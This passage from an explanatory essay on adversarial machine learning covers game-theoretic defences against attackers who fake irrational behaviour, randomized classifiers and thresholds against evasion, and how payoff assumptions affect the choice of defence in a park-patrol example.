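| Target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against an honest, rational attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker still prefers that target, so the defender gets 10. But if the attacker chooses targets at random, the defender learns that λ is 0 and moves the guard to target 2 to avoid the loss of 100. The defender's average utility then falls from 10 to −9.5, and the attacker's rises from 1 to 4.5.

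If the defender committed to guarding target 1 regardless of the data, the attacker would have no reason for this deception. He would get 1 by always attacking target 1 and 0.5 by choosing at random, so he would behave rationally, and the defender would get 10 again. But if the attacker really did choose at random, this commitment would give the defender an average of −45.

In larger games, Nguyen and colleagues divide the possible values of λ into intervals and give each interval its own defender strategy. Within an interval, the attacker does best by imitating the highest λ, because the defender's strategy stays the same and more rational choices give him higher utility. The algorithm tries each interval in turn as the one the defender wants him to choose. It makes the other intervals as unattractive to him as possible, then finds the best strategy for the defender that still gives him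 no reason to switch. The defender adopts whichever set of strategies gives the highest utility.

The experiments used games with 20 to 100 targets and averaged each result over 100 games. The defender's utility was much higher with the defence than without it. An attacker facing a naive defender usually imitated a low λ, but one facing the new policy chose a λ close to 10, the highest the experiment allowed. Finding the policy took about 25 minutes for 100 targets.

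### The same predictions, a different response

These defences leave the learning procedure alone and change what the defender does with the result. Researchers have done something similar with classifiers, mainly to counter evasion rather than poisoning. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses learning to infer what attackers want, and a separate optimization to choose how to act on that, accounting for evasion and the defender's practical limits.

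Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider a defender who has two trained classifiers and chooses randomly between them for each input. Let $p$ be the probability of using the first and $\Delta$ the share of inputs on which they disagree. If an attacker tailors an input to get past the first classifier, it succeeds with probability

$$p + (1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

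because it also gets past the second unless the two disagree about it. The attacker will target whichever classifier the defender uses more, so the defender should use each half the time. This lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to $1 - \Delta/2$.

The classifiers' accuracy before the attack doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits $\Delta$. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so randomizing can lower the attacker's success rate only to 98%. With less accurate classifiers it could fall further, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend choosing worse classifiers for this benefit. They find that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks should usually use the more accurate classifier alone. They measure success by error throughout, so a defender for whom some errors do more harm than others would need a different calculation.

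Lisý, Kessl and Pevný include those costs in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. They keep one classifier and randomize its threshold. For example, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts justify an inspection. The attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, while a low threshold makes the defender waste time on users who have forgotten their passwords.

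Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out the equilibrium of such a game. An attack $v$ earns the attacker $R(v)$, minus a cost $c_d$ if the defender detects it. The defender's utility is

$$U^D = -U^A - \frac{1-p}{p}\, c_{fa}\, P(\text{false alarm})$$

where $p$ is now the probability that a user is an attacker, $U^A$ is the attacker's utility and $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm. The defender loses nothing by using only simple classifiers that flag any behaviour whose reward to an attacker would exceed a threshold. But the threshold has to be random. If $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$ are the possible rewards, then in the middle of the range the probability of choosing threshold $r_i$ is

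$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

In one example, an attacker gains 1 each time he breaks into a server and loses 120 if caught. Each threshold in the range therefore has a probability of 1/120. One more break-in earns him 1 but also raises his expected loss by 120/120 = 1, so he has no preferred number of break-ins. He uses only the most rewarding attacks, in the same proportions as they appear in normal users' behaviour.

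This strategy guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium utility, even if the attacker is irrational or running a script. But the guarantee depends on a correct description of normal users, which an attacker might be able to poison. The model also assumes that the attacker benefits from an attack even if the defender detects it. This assumption fits a malicious app that earns money before an app store removes it, but not spam that never reaches the reader.

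Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a defender who starts using a second feature to detect attackers. The defender's utility rose while the attackers were unaware of the change, but most of the gain disappeared once they adapted. A tester who measured utility or accuracy before the attackers adapted would have overrated the new feature.

### Objections and replies

All these methods require someone to put numbers on the payoffs. *Adversarial classification* objects that game models usually assume both sides know each other's payoffs, which is unrealistic in security. Dritsoula and colleagues make this assumption. But it matters more for choosing a defence than for measuring harm. A park choosing a patrol plan has to predict what poachers will do, so it needs some idea of what they want. To measure its losses afterwards, it needs only its own payoffs and a record of what happened. Using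 accuracy instead doesn't avoid the need to set payoffs, because accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful.

A second difficulty is comparing results across applications. A reader can compare 98% accuracy on spam with 90% on traffic signs, with some caution, but can't compare a loss of 0.9 per poaching trip with a hospital's losses. The payoffs in generated games have no unit. One remedy is to report the share of the avoidable loss that a defence removes. In the park, the deception raised the loss from the 0.892 that the rangers could have achieved to 0.962. The plan based on the wide range lowered it to 0.909, which removed about three quarters of the avoidable loss. Unlike the ratio that Gan and colleagues use, this share stays the same if the park adds a constant to its utilities or measures them in another currency.

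The most serious objection is that the wrong utilities can lead to the wrong defence, as Biggio and Roli warned. The park's managers assumed that losing a rhino is 10 times as bad as losing an antelope, and they may be mistaken. The next table gives the park's loss per trip under each of the three patrol plans for other values of a rhino. It also gives the accuracy of the rangers' best guess, which is always the plain.

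| Patrol's time in the valley | Accuracy | Rhino worth 5 | Rhino worth 10 | Rhino worth 20 | Rhino worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no defence) | 96% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 91% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 83% | 93% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 1.38 |

If a rhino is worth 50 antelope, the two defences do more harm than the deception, because the poacher has tricked the rangers into guarding the rhinos, which they should have valued more highly anyway. The 83% plan is based on the correct λ, but it is the worst of the three when a rhino is worth 20 antelope or more.

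Managers could publish a table like this when they don't agree on the payoffs. Here the 91% plan beats the undefended one as long as a rhino is worth less than about 21 antelope, so they only need to decide whether a rhino is worth more or less than that. Dritsoula and colleagues similarly found that the attacker's best strategy in their model often stayed the same over a range of false alarm costs. Accuracy belongs in the table because it doesn't depend on anyone's values. But judged by accuracy alone, the undefended plan would rank first in every column, including the two where it loses the most.
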